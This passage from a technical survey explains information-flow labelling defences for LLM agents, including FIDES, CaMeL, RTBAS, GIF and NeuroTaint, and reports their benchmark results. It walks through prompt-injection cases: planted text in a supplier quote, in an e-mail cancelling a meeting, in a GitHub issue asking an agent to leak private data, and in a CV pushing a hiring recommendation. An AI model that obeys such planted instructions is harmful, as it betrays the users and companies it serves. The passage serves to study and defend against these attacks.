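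| Tool returns €50,000 | Untrusted | Buyer, finance |
| Model requests the order | Untrusted | Buyer, finance |

The loop blocks the order. The order violates the first policy because the context has been untrusted since the quote arrived. It also violates the second, because it would go to the supplier and the request for it comes from a context that contains the budget.

The budget figure comes back untrusted even though the finance department wrote it. Line 12 joins the data's label with the request's label, and by then untrusted text could have influenced which budget the model asked for. If the agent had looked up the budget before reading the quote, the figure would have kept its trusted label. The order request would still have been untrusted, because the model would have made it after reading the quote.

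The loop would also refuse a correctly read €92 or a genuine €42. This makes it effective against a manipulated quote, and it incidentally stops the misread one, but the agent can never complete a purchase that starts from a supplier's document. Biba's programs were restricted in a similar way after they read a single low-integrity object. FIDES also has mechanisms that hide untrusted data from the planning model so that the context can stay trusted.

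### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues say that the loop can enforce explicit secrecy, which they define for confidentiality. It means that if the agent takes the same path, the secret data makes no difference to the public result. Formally, let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the stored data that agree on everything public, and let *g* describe the combined effect on the stored data of the tool calls in one run that starts from *d*₁. Explicit secrecy requires that *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also agree on everything public, for every such run and every such *d*₂.

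Explicit secrecy deliberately ignores what somebody could learn from which path the agent took. Suppose the budget is secret, and an agent places an order only if the total is within it. The order form contains only a part number and a quantity, both public. Any run that places the order writes the same form whatever the budget is, so explicit secrecy holds. But if an order for €42,000 arrives, the supplier learns that the budget is at least €42,000. If the supplier could submit quotes repeatedly and see which ones succeed, it could halve the range of possible budgets each time, and sixteen quotes would be enough to find a whole-euro budget between €0 and €65,535.

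Non-interference would forbid this leak, but it would also forbid the purchase, because the decision to place an order depends on the budget however the agent words it. Costa and colleagues estimate that enforcing non-interference would essentially mean banning every tool that may write public data once the agent has called a tool that may read secrets. The equivalent rule for integrity would ban every tool that may write trusted data once the agent has read the quote. The agent could not even add a line to a trusted logbook saying that a quote had arrived. Costa and colleagues therefore accept the weaker property, as web browsers and the phone-monitoring system TaintDroid do.

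Taken literally, the paper's definition is weaker still. It treats the conversation as part of the path, so the arguments of each tool call stay fixed when *d*₂ replaces *d*₁. Suppose a tool returns the secret budget, 50,000, and the model copies it into a public note. The function *g* then writes "50,000" into the note whatever budget *d*₂ contains, so the condition holds even though the budget has leaked. In practice the labels would stop this, because the argument has the budget's label and the second policy refuses the call. The paper supports its claim with a lemma showing that *g* reproduces what a run did to the stored data, but has no theorem about the labelled loop itself. An engineer should rely more on what the labels and policies do than on the name of the property.

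The basic loop does more than explicit secrecy requires because line 9 also labels the model's choice of tool. The first policy can therefore refuse a call with harmless arguments if untrusted text may have prompted it. But, as with Denning's skipped statement, the policy can't catch untrusted text that causes the model not to make a call. For example, a rival supplier could hide a sentence in its quote saying that the company has cancelled the purchase. If the model ends the conversation as a result, no tool call reaches the policy check.

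### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the plan from the data. As Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe it, a privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second, quarantined model processes the untrusted text on its own. While the program runs, each value carries tags that describe its data and control relationships, and sensitive tools can check these tags. For the purchase, the privileged model might write:

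```
quote := read_quote()
price := quarantined_model("Extract the unit price", quote)
total := price * 1000
if total <= 50000 then place_order("P-117", 1000)
```

The program exists before any model reads the quote, so text planted in the quote can't add a step that e-mails the company's bank details to someone, though it can still change the price.

Garby and colleagues tested a small version of this design on an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an agent to find the sender's address in the latest e-mail and send that person a meeting reminder, but the e-mail contains planted text stating that the meeting is cancelled. An ordinary tool-calling agent sent a cancellation notice. The agent that wrote its program before reading the e-mail sent the reminder, with a subject and body from its plan. But the design protects only the parts of an action that the policy covers, and the policy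 in this example didn't require the recipient's address to be trusted. The address came from the untrusted e-mail, so different planted text could have redirected the reminder.

The CaMeL paper describes a correctness property but, according to Garby and colleagues, offers no formal proof. They define a lambda calculus for agents, a very small programming language built from functions, with precise rules for running a program. They add an operator that sends a value to a model and reads the reply back as data or code. The reply's label is the join of the conversation's label and the prompt's label, much as in FIDES. Other operators start a separate copy of the conversation or clear it, so a program can keep untrusted text out of the main conversation.

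The calculus also tracks implicit flows, which explicit secrecy does not cover. It does this with a program-counter label that rises inside a conditional, as in Fenton's machine. In the purchasing program, the total is untrusted, so everything inside the "if" becomes untrusted too, including the part number and quantity that the plan supplied. An ordering tool that accepts only trusted arguments would therefore reject the order. A check on only the origin of the part number and quantity would allow it, even though the decision to order depended on a misread price.

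To deal with skipped statements, the calculus forbids a program from adding to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. In one example, a program tells the model that *x* is false, then, if a secret is true, tells it to set *x* to true, and then asks for *x*. When the secret is false, the program skips the second message, the conversation keeps its public label, and the answer reveals the secret. The calculus prevents this by stopping the program when it tries to send the second message. Anyone who sees the program stop can still learn the secret, so the guarantee covers only pairs of runs that both finish.

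For those runs, Garby and colleagues prove non-interference, which means that if two programs differ only in parts that an observer at some level may not see, their results look the same to that observer. The theorem restricts how programs test labels, because the result of a test can itself reveal information. Suppose the levels are low, middle and high. One value is "true" with a middle label, and another has a middle label on the outside but contains a "false" labelled high. An observer at the low level should not be able to distinguish them, but the test "is this at most middle?" succeeds on the first and fails on the second. The theorem therefore applies to programs that never test labels, that use only one label besides the lowest, or that use only two safer kinds of test. One stops the program when the test fails, and the other gives its result a label high enough to cover what the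 result reveals. A pipeline that tracks only trusted and untrusted data can test its labels freely, but one that also tracks secrets has to use the safer tests.

The theorem assumes that a model always gives the same reply to the same conversation, which deployed models often don't. It also assumes that all data is in the program from the start, with none arriving from outside tools during the run. The proof doesn't show how much useful work such an agent could do, and Garby and colleagues have not yet tested their language on a standard set of agent tasks. They are also sceptical of explicit secrecy for languages like theirs, where programs can pass functions as values. This makes data and control hard to separate, and leaks through control can be very efficient.

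### Labels in working software

By June 2026, Microsoft had published prototypes that carry these labels between real tools. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tool servers. MCP messages have an optional metadata field called "_meta", and software that doesn't understand its contents can ignore it. The prototypes store labels there, in both tool requests and tool results. Adapted to the purchase, a labelled request might look like this:

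```
{
  "name": "place_order",
  "arguments": { "part": "P-117", "quantity": 1000 },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": { "integrity": "untrusted",
             "confidentiality": ["buyer", "finance"] },
      "$.arguments.part": { "integrity": "trusted",
                            "confidentiality": "public" }
    }
  }
}
```

The dollar sign stands for the whole request, and the longer path stands for one argument. A label applies to everything nested inside the item it names, unless an inner item has its own label. The quantity in this request is therefore untrusted, while the part number is trusted. This keeps one untrusted field in a packed record from making the other fields untrusted, as long as the tool that produces the record gives each field its own label.

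A server can also publish a policy for each of its tools. Microsoft's example governs posts to a Teams channel. If the context is trusted, the agent may post. If it isn't, the policy looks up the channel's members and allows the post if all of them may already read the content. Otherwise it prompts the user with the names of the people who would gain access.

GitHub's MCP server can label whole results if the user switches the feature on. It labels files and issues from public repositories public and untrusted, and those from private repositories private and trusted. Researchers had demonstrated an attack about a year earlier in which someone opened an issue in a public repository with instructions for the agent to copy private data into a comment. With labels, an agent that has read both a public and a private repository has an untrusted and private context, and a policy forbids it to post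 publicly. An agent that works only in public or only in private repositories can finish its task without asking for approval. The server labels text only by where it is stored, so if an employee pastes a stranger's message into a private issue, the server labels it trusted.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, had experimental support for trust labels behind a setting called FIDES_IFC. Much like the basic loop, it kept one label for the whole context, updated it after each tool result and attached it to each request. It enforced policies only for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server and did not yet support other MCP servers. Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes the checks in a Python security module. Code that runs after each tool call updates the context label and puts untrusted content in variables outside the model's view. Code that runs before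 each call applies the policy and either blocks a call that violates it or asks for human approval, depending on how the developer configures it.

Most existing servers send no labels. Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between the agent and such a server and adds them. To set it up, somebody has to describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that labels its results, and choose or write a policy. A simpler option uses hints that MCP tools can already declare, such as whether a tool only reads data and whether it reaches the open internet. The gateway can then assume that every argument may influence the result, treat anything from the open internet as untrusted, and treat anything behind a login as private. A password-protected supplier portal would so count as private, which determines who may see the quote but not whether anyone should trust it.

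The label format was still Microsoft's own convention, and the company planned to work with the MCP community on a common proposal. Until servers agree on what the labels mean, two of them can send "trusted" for different reasons. The format has fields for integrity and confidentiality but none for how likely a value is to be wrong.

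## Keeping the label from covering everything

The basic loop refuses every order based on a supplier's quote. This is an example of over-tainting, security engineers' term for a mark spreading to so many values that it no longer distinguishes between them. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how language models work, since any input token (a word or piece of a word) may influence any output token. In ordinary code, an engineer can see that the line computing a delivery date never uses the price, so a mark on the price doesn't need to spread to the date. A model call has no such lines to inspect, so the loop gives each reply the label of the whole context.

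One untrusted document therefore marks every later action. The system must refuse those actions or ask a person to approve them. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of checking requests when they get too many.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured the downside with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, in which planted text tries to make the agent do something else. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and averaged the results over five runs.

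With no attack under way, a basic agent completed 75.0% of the workspace tasks, 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. When the program enforced its policies, those figures fell to 37.0%, 37.5% and 20.0%. Completion of the travel tasks rose from 70.0% to 73.0%, a change smaller than the spread of about 5.5 points between runs.

Travel avoided this problem because the policies differed between tools. Transferring money, changing a password or adding someone to a Slack channel required a trusted context. Sending an e-mail or creating a calendar event was also allowed from an untrusted context if every recipient was permitted to read the content and it contained no untrusted link. Many travel tasks needed only the more lenient tools and never disclosed anything to the wrong reader. The context was marked as untrusted just as much as in the other environments, but few of the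 tools required a trusted one.

### Hiding marked data in variables

The full version of FIDES keeps the context trusted by hiding marked data from the planning model. When a tool returns a result, the program compares each field's label with the context's label. If the field's label is more restrictive, the program stores the field in memory and shows the model only a variable name. Other fields stay visible. The model can use the variable name as an argument in a later tool call, and the program then substitutes the stored value and its label.

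Suppose the buyer only wants the agent to file the supplier's offer. The planning model could request two calls:

```
read_quote()                            returns #quote.price (hidden)
record_offer("P-117", #quote.price)
```

As in CaMeL, the model chose both tools without reading the quote, so text planted in the quote can't add a third call. The choice of tool and the part number are trusted, but the price is untrusted. A policy can allow that combination, whereas the basic loop would have marked everything in the second call as untrusted.

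With this method, the agent can't base its next step on data it hasn't read. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contains. Formally, if *t*(*d*) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the stored data is *d*, the task is data-independent when the sets *t*(*d*) for all possible *d* share at least one sequence. Filing the offer is data-independent because the same two calls work for both €42 and €92. The full purchase is not, because the agent should place an order at €42 but not at €92.

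### Letting an isolated model read it

Some tasks, such as summarising the quote for the finance department, require a model to read the hidden text but not to change the plan. For these, FIDES has a second, isolated model with no tools, much like the quarantined model in CaMeL. The planning model sends it a question and a list of variables. The program stores the reply in a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels of the context and of all the variables the isolated model read.

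Planted text can still mislead the isolated model. Costa and colleagues describe an e-mail with instructions to produce an empty summary. The agent would then send the empty summary to the right person, because the attack changes an argument but not the plan. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well, but it would forbid the summary. Each question also adds a model call, which takes time and money.

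The planning model needs some information from the quote to complete the purchase, but FIDES can limit how much it receives. The planning model specifies a type for the answer, such as a Boolean (yes or no) or a choice from a fixed list. The isolated model's answer is held to that type by constrained decoding, which prevents a model from generating any token that would break a required format. The type becomes part of the label, and the types form their own lattice, ordered by how much information they can carry: Boolean ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text. A Boolean carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three, while free text has no fixed limit. A policy can then allow an untrusted Boolean where it would block an untrusted sentence.

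```
quote  := read_quote()                                     hidden
answer := isolated_model("Do 1,000 units cost at most
                          €50,000?", quote, type = bool)   hidden
inspect(answer)                                            shows: true
place_order("P-117", 1000)
```

Restricting the answer to a Boolean limits what an attacker can do, but planted text in the quote can still turn a "no" into a "yes", and in this purchase that answer decides whether the company spends €92,000. An honest misreading of the quote can cause the same error. The one-bit limit also applies to each answer separately. Ten answers can carry ten bits, but the label looks the same after ten questions as after one, because the join of two Booleans in the lattice of types is a Boolean. A designer who relies on the limit has to keep a separate count of the questions.

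### What FIDES achieved in the tests

To test security, Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment, using planted text written as if the attacker knew the agent's tools. AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targeted it. This tests enforcement separately from labelling, because no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. A company labelling its own data can't rule out such attacks.

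The tested version omitted constrained decoding because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it. The results therefore cover variables, the isolated model, and a tool that reveals a variable in full and marks the context accordingly, but they don't measure how well typed answers work.

Without policies, the benchmark counted 160 successful attacks on the basic agent, 23 on FIDES and 12 on a simpler version that had variables but no way to read them. Costa and colleagues checked the cases by hand and counted 152, 21 and 0. FIDES allowed 21 because the planning model could reveal an untrusted variable and carry on. An existing defence called Tool Filter, which uses a model to remove unneeded tools at the start, allowed 20. With policies enforced, the benchmark counted 20 successful attacks on the basic agent (though its figures for the four environments add up to 18), 3 on FIDES and 14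 on the variables-only version. The manual count was zero for all three.

The meaning of the zero result depends on the corrections. In some cases the benchmark had counted a tool request that the policy then blocked. In others the attack achieved something that the policy allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. The remaining corrections concern planted text that changed only the agent's words, for example by making it praise a particular place to visit. Costa and colleagues exclude these because the attack neither redirected the agent's actions nor leaked confidential data. A buyer who relies on an agent's summary of several quotes might well want to count them. FIDES keeps the untrusted label on such text, so an interface could show the label to the buyer.

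The following table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed with policies enforced and no attack. The agents used GPT-4o except in the column for o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The last column gives the share of tasks that are not data-independent even with an isolated model.

| Environment | Basic agent | Variables only | FIDES | FIDES with o1 | Data-dependent tasks |
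|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 73.0 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 37.5 | 56.3 | 52.5 | 56.2 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 20.0 | 35.2 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 42.9 |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. It did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks, where the policies had not lowered the basic agent's score and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, for instance by confusing their names. The variables-only version's scores overstate its ability. No travel task can be solved without reading hidden data, yet this version completed 44% of them with GPT-4o and 4% with o1. In some cases GPT-4o guessed a good hotel without seeing any ratings.

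Hiding data itself reduces how many tasks an agent completes, apart from any effect of the policies. With policy checks switched off, FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than the basic agent's with GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points lower with o1. Both models date from 2024, so the drop may well be smaller with current ones.

A better model cannot do much about the data-dependent tasks. If FIDES completed every other task, it would reach about 56% in banking and 57% in Slack, and with o1 it was already close to both. Many of the banking failures were intended. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and reading the file marks the context as untrusted. Some data-dependent tasks succeeded by luck. In one, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden,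 so the agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the context was still trusted, but the agent had less evidence than the task called for.

### Keeping only the labels an answer needs

A program can let the model read everything, instead of hiding marked text, and then work out which sources the answer needed. Suppose an agent looks up the unit price of a part and finds it in both the supplier's quote and the company's signed contract. Joining the labels marks the answer as untrusted because of the quote, even though the contract alone would have produced the same answer.

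Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, keep only the labels of documents that influenced the answer. The model first answers using all the documents. The program then leaves out those with the more restrictive labels and computes how readily the model would produce the same answer from the rest. The measure is perplexity. If the model gives the *n* tokens of the answer the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

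perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Lower perplexity means that the model assigns the answer a higher probability. The program accepts the smaller set of documents if perplexity rises by no more than a tolerance *λ*. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.8 with all the documents and 0.7 with the smaller set, perplexity rises from 1.25 to about 1.43, so the program accepts the smaller set when *λ* = 0.2. If the probability with the smaller set were 0.5, perplexity would rise to 2 and the program would keep the original label.

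The model then answers again from the accepted documents alone. The program returns only this new answer, with the documents' label. If the program misjudged the quote's influence, the new answer may be worse, but it can't contain anything taken from the quote.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They wrote 40 agent conversations, 20 of which had a label that could be improved. The method improved 17 of these labels with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the model which documents had mattered improved 9 with the smaller model and 16 with the larger. A larger test used pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not, and 3,465 questions, of which 647 allowed an improvement. The method found 57% of these improvements with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. Of the improvements it made, 23% with the smaller model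 and 19% with the larger dropped a document that the reference answer needed. The best value of *λ* also differed considerably between datasets, so an engineer would have to tune it for each application.

RTBAS, a related system by Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to every step of an agent. They object that searching through sets of labels could take 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels, although Siddiqui and colleagues expect far fewer when the labels form a simple ranking. RTBAS instead predicts which parts of the conversation the next step depends on and joins only their labels. It blanks out everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one, and the model continues from the rest. If the model then requests a tool call that the policy doesn't allow with the joined label, the program asks the user.

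Zhong and colleagues built two versions of the predictor. One is a second language model that reads the conversation and names the relevant parts. The other uses attention scores, which estimate how much harder it would be for a model to predict its output without a given input token. A small neural network then uses the scores for each part to classify it as relevant or not. They trained this network on 40 labelled cases from AgentDojo and reported 81% accuracy on test data.

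In the AgentDojo evaluation, again with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One case escaped tracking because the planted text was in data labelled as the user's own writing. With the language-model predictor, task completion was less than 1% below that of an undefended agent under attack and 10% below without attacks. With the attention-based predictor, the losses were 3% and 7.4%. On the Slack tasks, completion without attacks fell to 22% with the language-model predictor and 33% with the attention-based one, since many of those tasks require the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted web page. The test skipped every call that needed the user's approval, so a real user could have recovered some of these tasks. With RTBAS, the banking tasks cost about twice as much and took about twice as long.

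Zhong and colleagues also tested privacy separately, on 37 tasks they wrote, and the results show how hard the prediction is. The language-model predictor identified exactly the right set of private data for 70% of tool calls. The attention-based predictor did so for 57.3%, barely above the 56.7% from assuming that every call uses all the private data in the conversation.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a wrong prediction can't compromise security, because the model never sees the text that the program has blanked out. Siddiqui and colleagues make the same argument about answering again from fewer documents. Both arguments hold for the content of the answer if the labels are correct. But both programs examine all the sources to decide what to leave out, so untrusted text can still influence that choice (an implicit flow). Siddiqui and colleagues note that an attacker could use distracting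 text to stop the system from ever improving a label.

An answer can also become less accurate when its label improves. If the program wrongly leaves out the quote, the model may give an outdated price from an old contract, and the answer will be labelled trusted with no sign that a newer source existed. In the purchase example, neither method should remove the mark from the order, because the total depends on a price found only in the quote. The methods help with values that came after the quote in the conversation but don't depend on it, such as the budget figure that the basic loop had marked.

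### Measuring the strength of influence

So far, each source either counts as an influence or doesn't. Geometric Information Flow (GIF), a method by Štorek and colleagues, measures how strongly each passage of the input influences each output. A model represents every input token as a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF estimates how far small random changes to one passage's embeddings, with everything else fixed, would shift the probabilities of the next output token. If the probabilities barely move, the output reveals little about the passage.

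The unit is the bit, and the quantity is mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. Computing it exactly for a large model is infeasible, so GIF approximates the model near the given prompt by a channel with a simple formula. A random input *U* with variance *τ* in each direction passes through a matrix *A*, and independent noise with variance 1 is added to the result. The information that gets through is

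*I* = ½ log₂ det(**I** + *τAA*ᵀ)

where **I** is the identity matrix and det the determinant. With a single direction of change, *A* is just a number *a* and the formula becomes ½ log₂(1 + *τa*²). If *a* is zero, the output doesn't respond and the flow is zero bits. If *τa*² is 3, the flow is one bit, and if it is 15, two bits. A program can estimate the result from the model's derivatives without trying out any rewritten prompts.

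Štorek and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that screens job applications. Its instructions require at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV contains planted text with instructions to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted text, 27 to the company's instructions and 16 to everything else. A trusted/untrusted label would have marked the recommendation as untrusted for any CV, including an honest one.

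GIF was tested on three agent benchmarks with six open models. It missed almost none of the harmful flows, but a method can achieve that by flagging a great deal, so GIF was also used to select passages for a small language model to judge. This combination was at least as accurate as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judging alone, at less than one eightieth of the inference cost. GIF needs access to a model's internals, which many commercial models don't offer. In the experiments, flows measured on a small open model carried over to models up to 200 times larger, which is encouraging but only an empirical result.

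A computer-checked proof shows that the score doesn't underestimate the true flow for small changes around one fixed prompt, under certain smoothness assumptions. Replacing a sentence with a different one isn't a small change, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who does that. It also doesn't verify any deployed model. A score in bits therefore guarantees less here than in FIDES, where a yes-or-no answer can't carry more than one bit whatever the attacker writes. An engineer also has to choose a threshold, and flows below it pass unmarked. Strong influence can also be legitimate, since the price on an honest quote should strongly influence the total.

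### Model calls inside ordinary programs

Many pipelines are ordinary programs that call a model at a few points, and engineers would like to find risky flows in them before running them. Tools that trace data through source code need a summary of what each function does with its inputs, and a model call has none. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. It classifies each value that a program inserts into a prompt by what happens to that value in the model's output.

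Their scheme has 24 categories, most of which fall on a scale that runs from exact copying, through paraphrase, summary and reduction to a single signal such as a score, to no visible effect. Several would apply to the purchase. For example, the extraction model copies the price, and the budget model reduces the total to a yes or no. Xu and colleagues applied the scheme to 9,083 pairs from 4,154 Python files, each made up of an inserted value and an output. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 filled in plausible values, generated the outputs and assigned the categories. On a sample of 200, its choices agreed well with those of two human reviewers. In 15.4% of the pairs the value was blocked, meaning the model ignored it, refused or lacked what it needed to use it.

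Xu and colleagues then tested whether knowing what happens inside a model call helps predict which values can reach a dangerous command, such as one that runs generated code. Reviewers had judged 353 combinations of value and command and found 110 real risks. Marking everything caught all 110 but raised 243 false alarms. Dropping the values whose categories were all blocked reduced the false alarms to 204 but missed 2 real risks. Xu and colleagues gave the remaining combinations to a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, which checked in the source code whether the model call's output could reach the command. That left 2 false alarms and 14 missed risks. Most of the drop in false alarms therefore came from tracing the code after the model call rather than from knowing what happened inside it.

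The categories also help programmers see which lines of code could affect a model call. Leaving out code that only feeds blocked values shortened the list of such lines by 15% in the 26 files where it removed anything, but by just 1.3% across all 295 files.

This approach is less sound than the others. Of the 41 combinations that the categories ruled out, 2 were real risks, partly because an instruction can subtly shape the code a model writes even when the model appears to ignore it. Overall, the two-stage method missed 14 of 110, or about 13%. Each category is also based on the output for one plausible value, and a model that ignores an ordinary value in a prompt may still follow one an attacker wrote.

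## Keeping lineage when text is rewritten or remembered

Most of the methods described so far attach a label to something visible to the program, such as a variable, a field or a message. The label is easily lost when a model rewrites the text or an agent saves it for later. In the purchase, the budget model might write "the parts cost comfortably less than we planned". That sentence contains no string from the quote, so a search for copied text finds nothing. The quote can also influence an action without supplying any of its content, which is called an implicit flow. For example, a sentence in the quote could lead the agent to use a different tool. If the agent saves the price in a notes database, another session may read it a week later. That session starts with a trusted context, and if the database kept only the text, the note comes back without its label.

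Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint for these situations. It logs what an agent does and then searches the log for paths from sources to sinks. Their examples include an agent that rewrites a private note into a polished memo, a search result that changes which tool an agent calls, and a financial forecast that an agent stores in one session and uses in a report days later.

### Reconstructing a path from the log

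NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph where each node is a tool call and each edge connects a call to a later one it may have influenced. Each node records the tool's name, its arguments, the session and the labels of any sources that may have reached it. Each label identifies a source event and has a confidence score between 0 and 1.

When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels next to the text, and at the end of the session it saves the whole graph to disk. If a later session retrieves the text, NeuroTaint restores its labels. Retrieval alone doesn't raise an alarm, because the text may not affect what the agent does next. When the agent calls a sink, such as the ordering tool, NeuroTaint collects every source whose labels lead to that call and looks for each source's content in the call's arguments, starting with the comparison that takes the least compute.

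| Comparison | What counts as a match | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted code | A unique random code that NeuroTaint added to the source text appears in the arguments | A rewrite can drop the code, and the program may be unable to alter the source |
| Shared text | The longest common subsequence is at least 15% as long as the shorter text | Complete rewriting removes the overlap |
| Similar meaning | The two texts' embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60, or 0.85 for retrieved text | One relevant sentence barely affects the embedding of a long page |
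| Similar meaning, in pieces | A group of sentences from the source is similar enough to the arguments | Texts on the same topic can match by coincidence |

An embedding here represents the meaning of a whole text instead of a single token. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Cosine similarity is better for matching paraphrases than for comparing figures. "The unit price is €42" and "the unit price is €92" are likely to have very similar embeddings, so a match shows that two texts are about the same thing, but they may still disagree.

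The shared-text comparison can also produce false matches when it runs character by character, because a common subsequence may contain gaps. For example, the quantity "1000" would match any page with a 1 followed somewhere by three zeros. Comparing words or unbroken stretches of text avoids this.

### Removing a source to test its influence

If no comparison finds a match, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the decision to make the call. It replaces the source's text in the conversation with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found". It then gives a language model both versions and has it predict whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments. If the model predicts that it would not, NeuroTaint reports an influence. When several sources could be responsible, NeuroTaint replaces them one at a time.

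The purchase shows why such a test is useful. The order contains only a part number and a quantity, both already in the buyer's request, so comparing texts can't show whether the quote mattered. Without the quote, however, the agent has no price to compare with the budget and shouldn't place the order, so the quote influenced the order. The test would give the same result for an honest, correctly read quote, so it can't show whether the influence was legitimate.

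NeuroTaint's weakest part is that its model only predicts what the agent would do, without running the agent again. The confidence score is also the model's own estimate, which nobody has calibrated. Siddiqui and colleagues' method removes documents and generates a new answer without them. Wang and colleagues also describe AgenTracer, which replays runs with altered steps and injected faults to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. Replays take more computation, and a model that answers differently each time may need several, but they test the agent's actual behaviour.

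Replacing sources one at a time can also miss an influence. Suppose the supplier states the same wrong price in the quote and in a covering e-mail. If only one is removed, the agent can still find the price in the other and place the order. From these tests, an engineer could wrongly conclude that the order didn't depend on the supplier's price. The engineer can avoid this by also testing what happens when everything from that supplier is removed at once.

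### The TaintBench results

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled paths from sources to sinks, so they built one. TaintBench has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 frameworks for building agents. In only half of the scenarios is content from the source supposed to reach or influence the sink. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini acted as the agent. Each scenario ran five times, and an alarm counted only if the detector flagged the scenario in at least three runs.

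NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline modelled on FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which reflects both missed flows and false alarms, was 0.928, and the baseline's was 0.522.

| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Real flows* | | | |
| Copied or nearly copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
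| Text rewritten over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on the action only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Reuse across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| *No flow* | | | |
| Source and sink both present | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Content the model already knew | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |

NeuroTaint improves most on stored information and on influence without copied content, the cases it was designed for. But it raised a false alarm in every scenario where the output only shared a topic with the source. In the purchase example, it might wrongly trace a report based on the company's own contract to a supplier's quote for the same part.

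The single false alarm among the 140 ordinary controls looks much better, but it is hard to interpret because Cai and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies, instead of the usual 0.60. If those are the policies for scenarios without a flow, the higher threshold depended on knowing which scenarios were harmless, which nobody would know in advance in real use.

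The scores make the comparison with FIDES look more informative than it is. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have an F1 of 0.667, above the baseline's 0.522, so excessive flagging alone can't explain the baseline's low score. On four of the frameworks it flagged nothing and missed all 40 flows. Excluding those frameworks raises its F1 only to about 0.58.

The basic loop that Costa and colleagues describe should miss far fewer flows, because it applies its untrusted label to every later call in the session, even one where the text affected only the choice of tool. Its labels on stored data would also last into another session if the software saved them with the data. The baseline's misses therefore seem to come largely from how it was built, and are not evidence that FIDES's rules would miss the same flows.

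The two systems also have different purposes. FIDES deliberately labels too much because it has to stop a call before an attacker can benefit from it. NeuroTaint was tested on completed runs, where an alarm about an order might arrive after the supplier has started work. Its overhead is low, at about 0.25 seconds per unit of execution and an average of 457 tokens per removal test, so a pipeline could possibly run it before important calls. But it missed 13 of 200 flows, and an attacker who knew the thresholds could try to stay below them.

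There is little outside evidence to settle the matter. The systems were nearly or exactly tied on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two existing benchmarks whose labels concern unsafe actions. Two of TaintBench's creators checked its labels and finalized them before comparing the detectors. This prevented later adjustments, but the check was not independent. Wang and colleagues list both NeuroTaint and FIDES as not yet peer reviewed at the time of their survey. They also point out that one run can have several defensible dependency graphs, because annotators may disagree about whether a step depended on text that was present but unnecessary.

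Cai and colleagues repeated the test with stronger models as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall, the share of intended flows it found, fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. NeuroTaint may not have become worse at finding flows, because the labels describe what each scenario was designed to cause. If the agent ignored the planted text, no flow occurred, but the scenario still counted as a miss.

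In another experiment, a model reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged in the main test and decided whether each action was unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also dismissed 8 of the 187 real flows. It had instructions to treat the benchmark's artificial markers as sensitive content, so the task was probably easier than reviewing a company's real logs.

### Sending a record along with the claim

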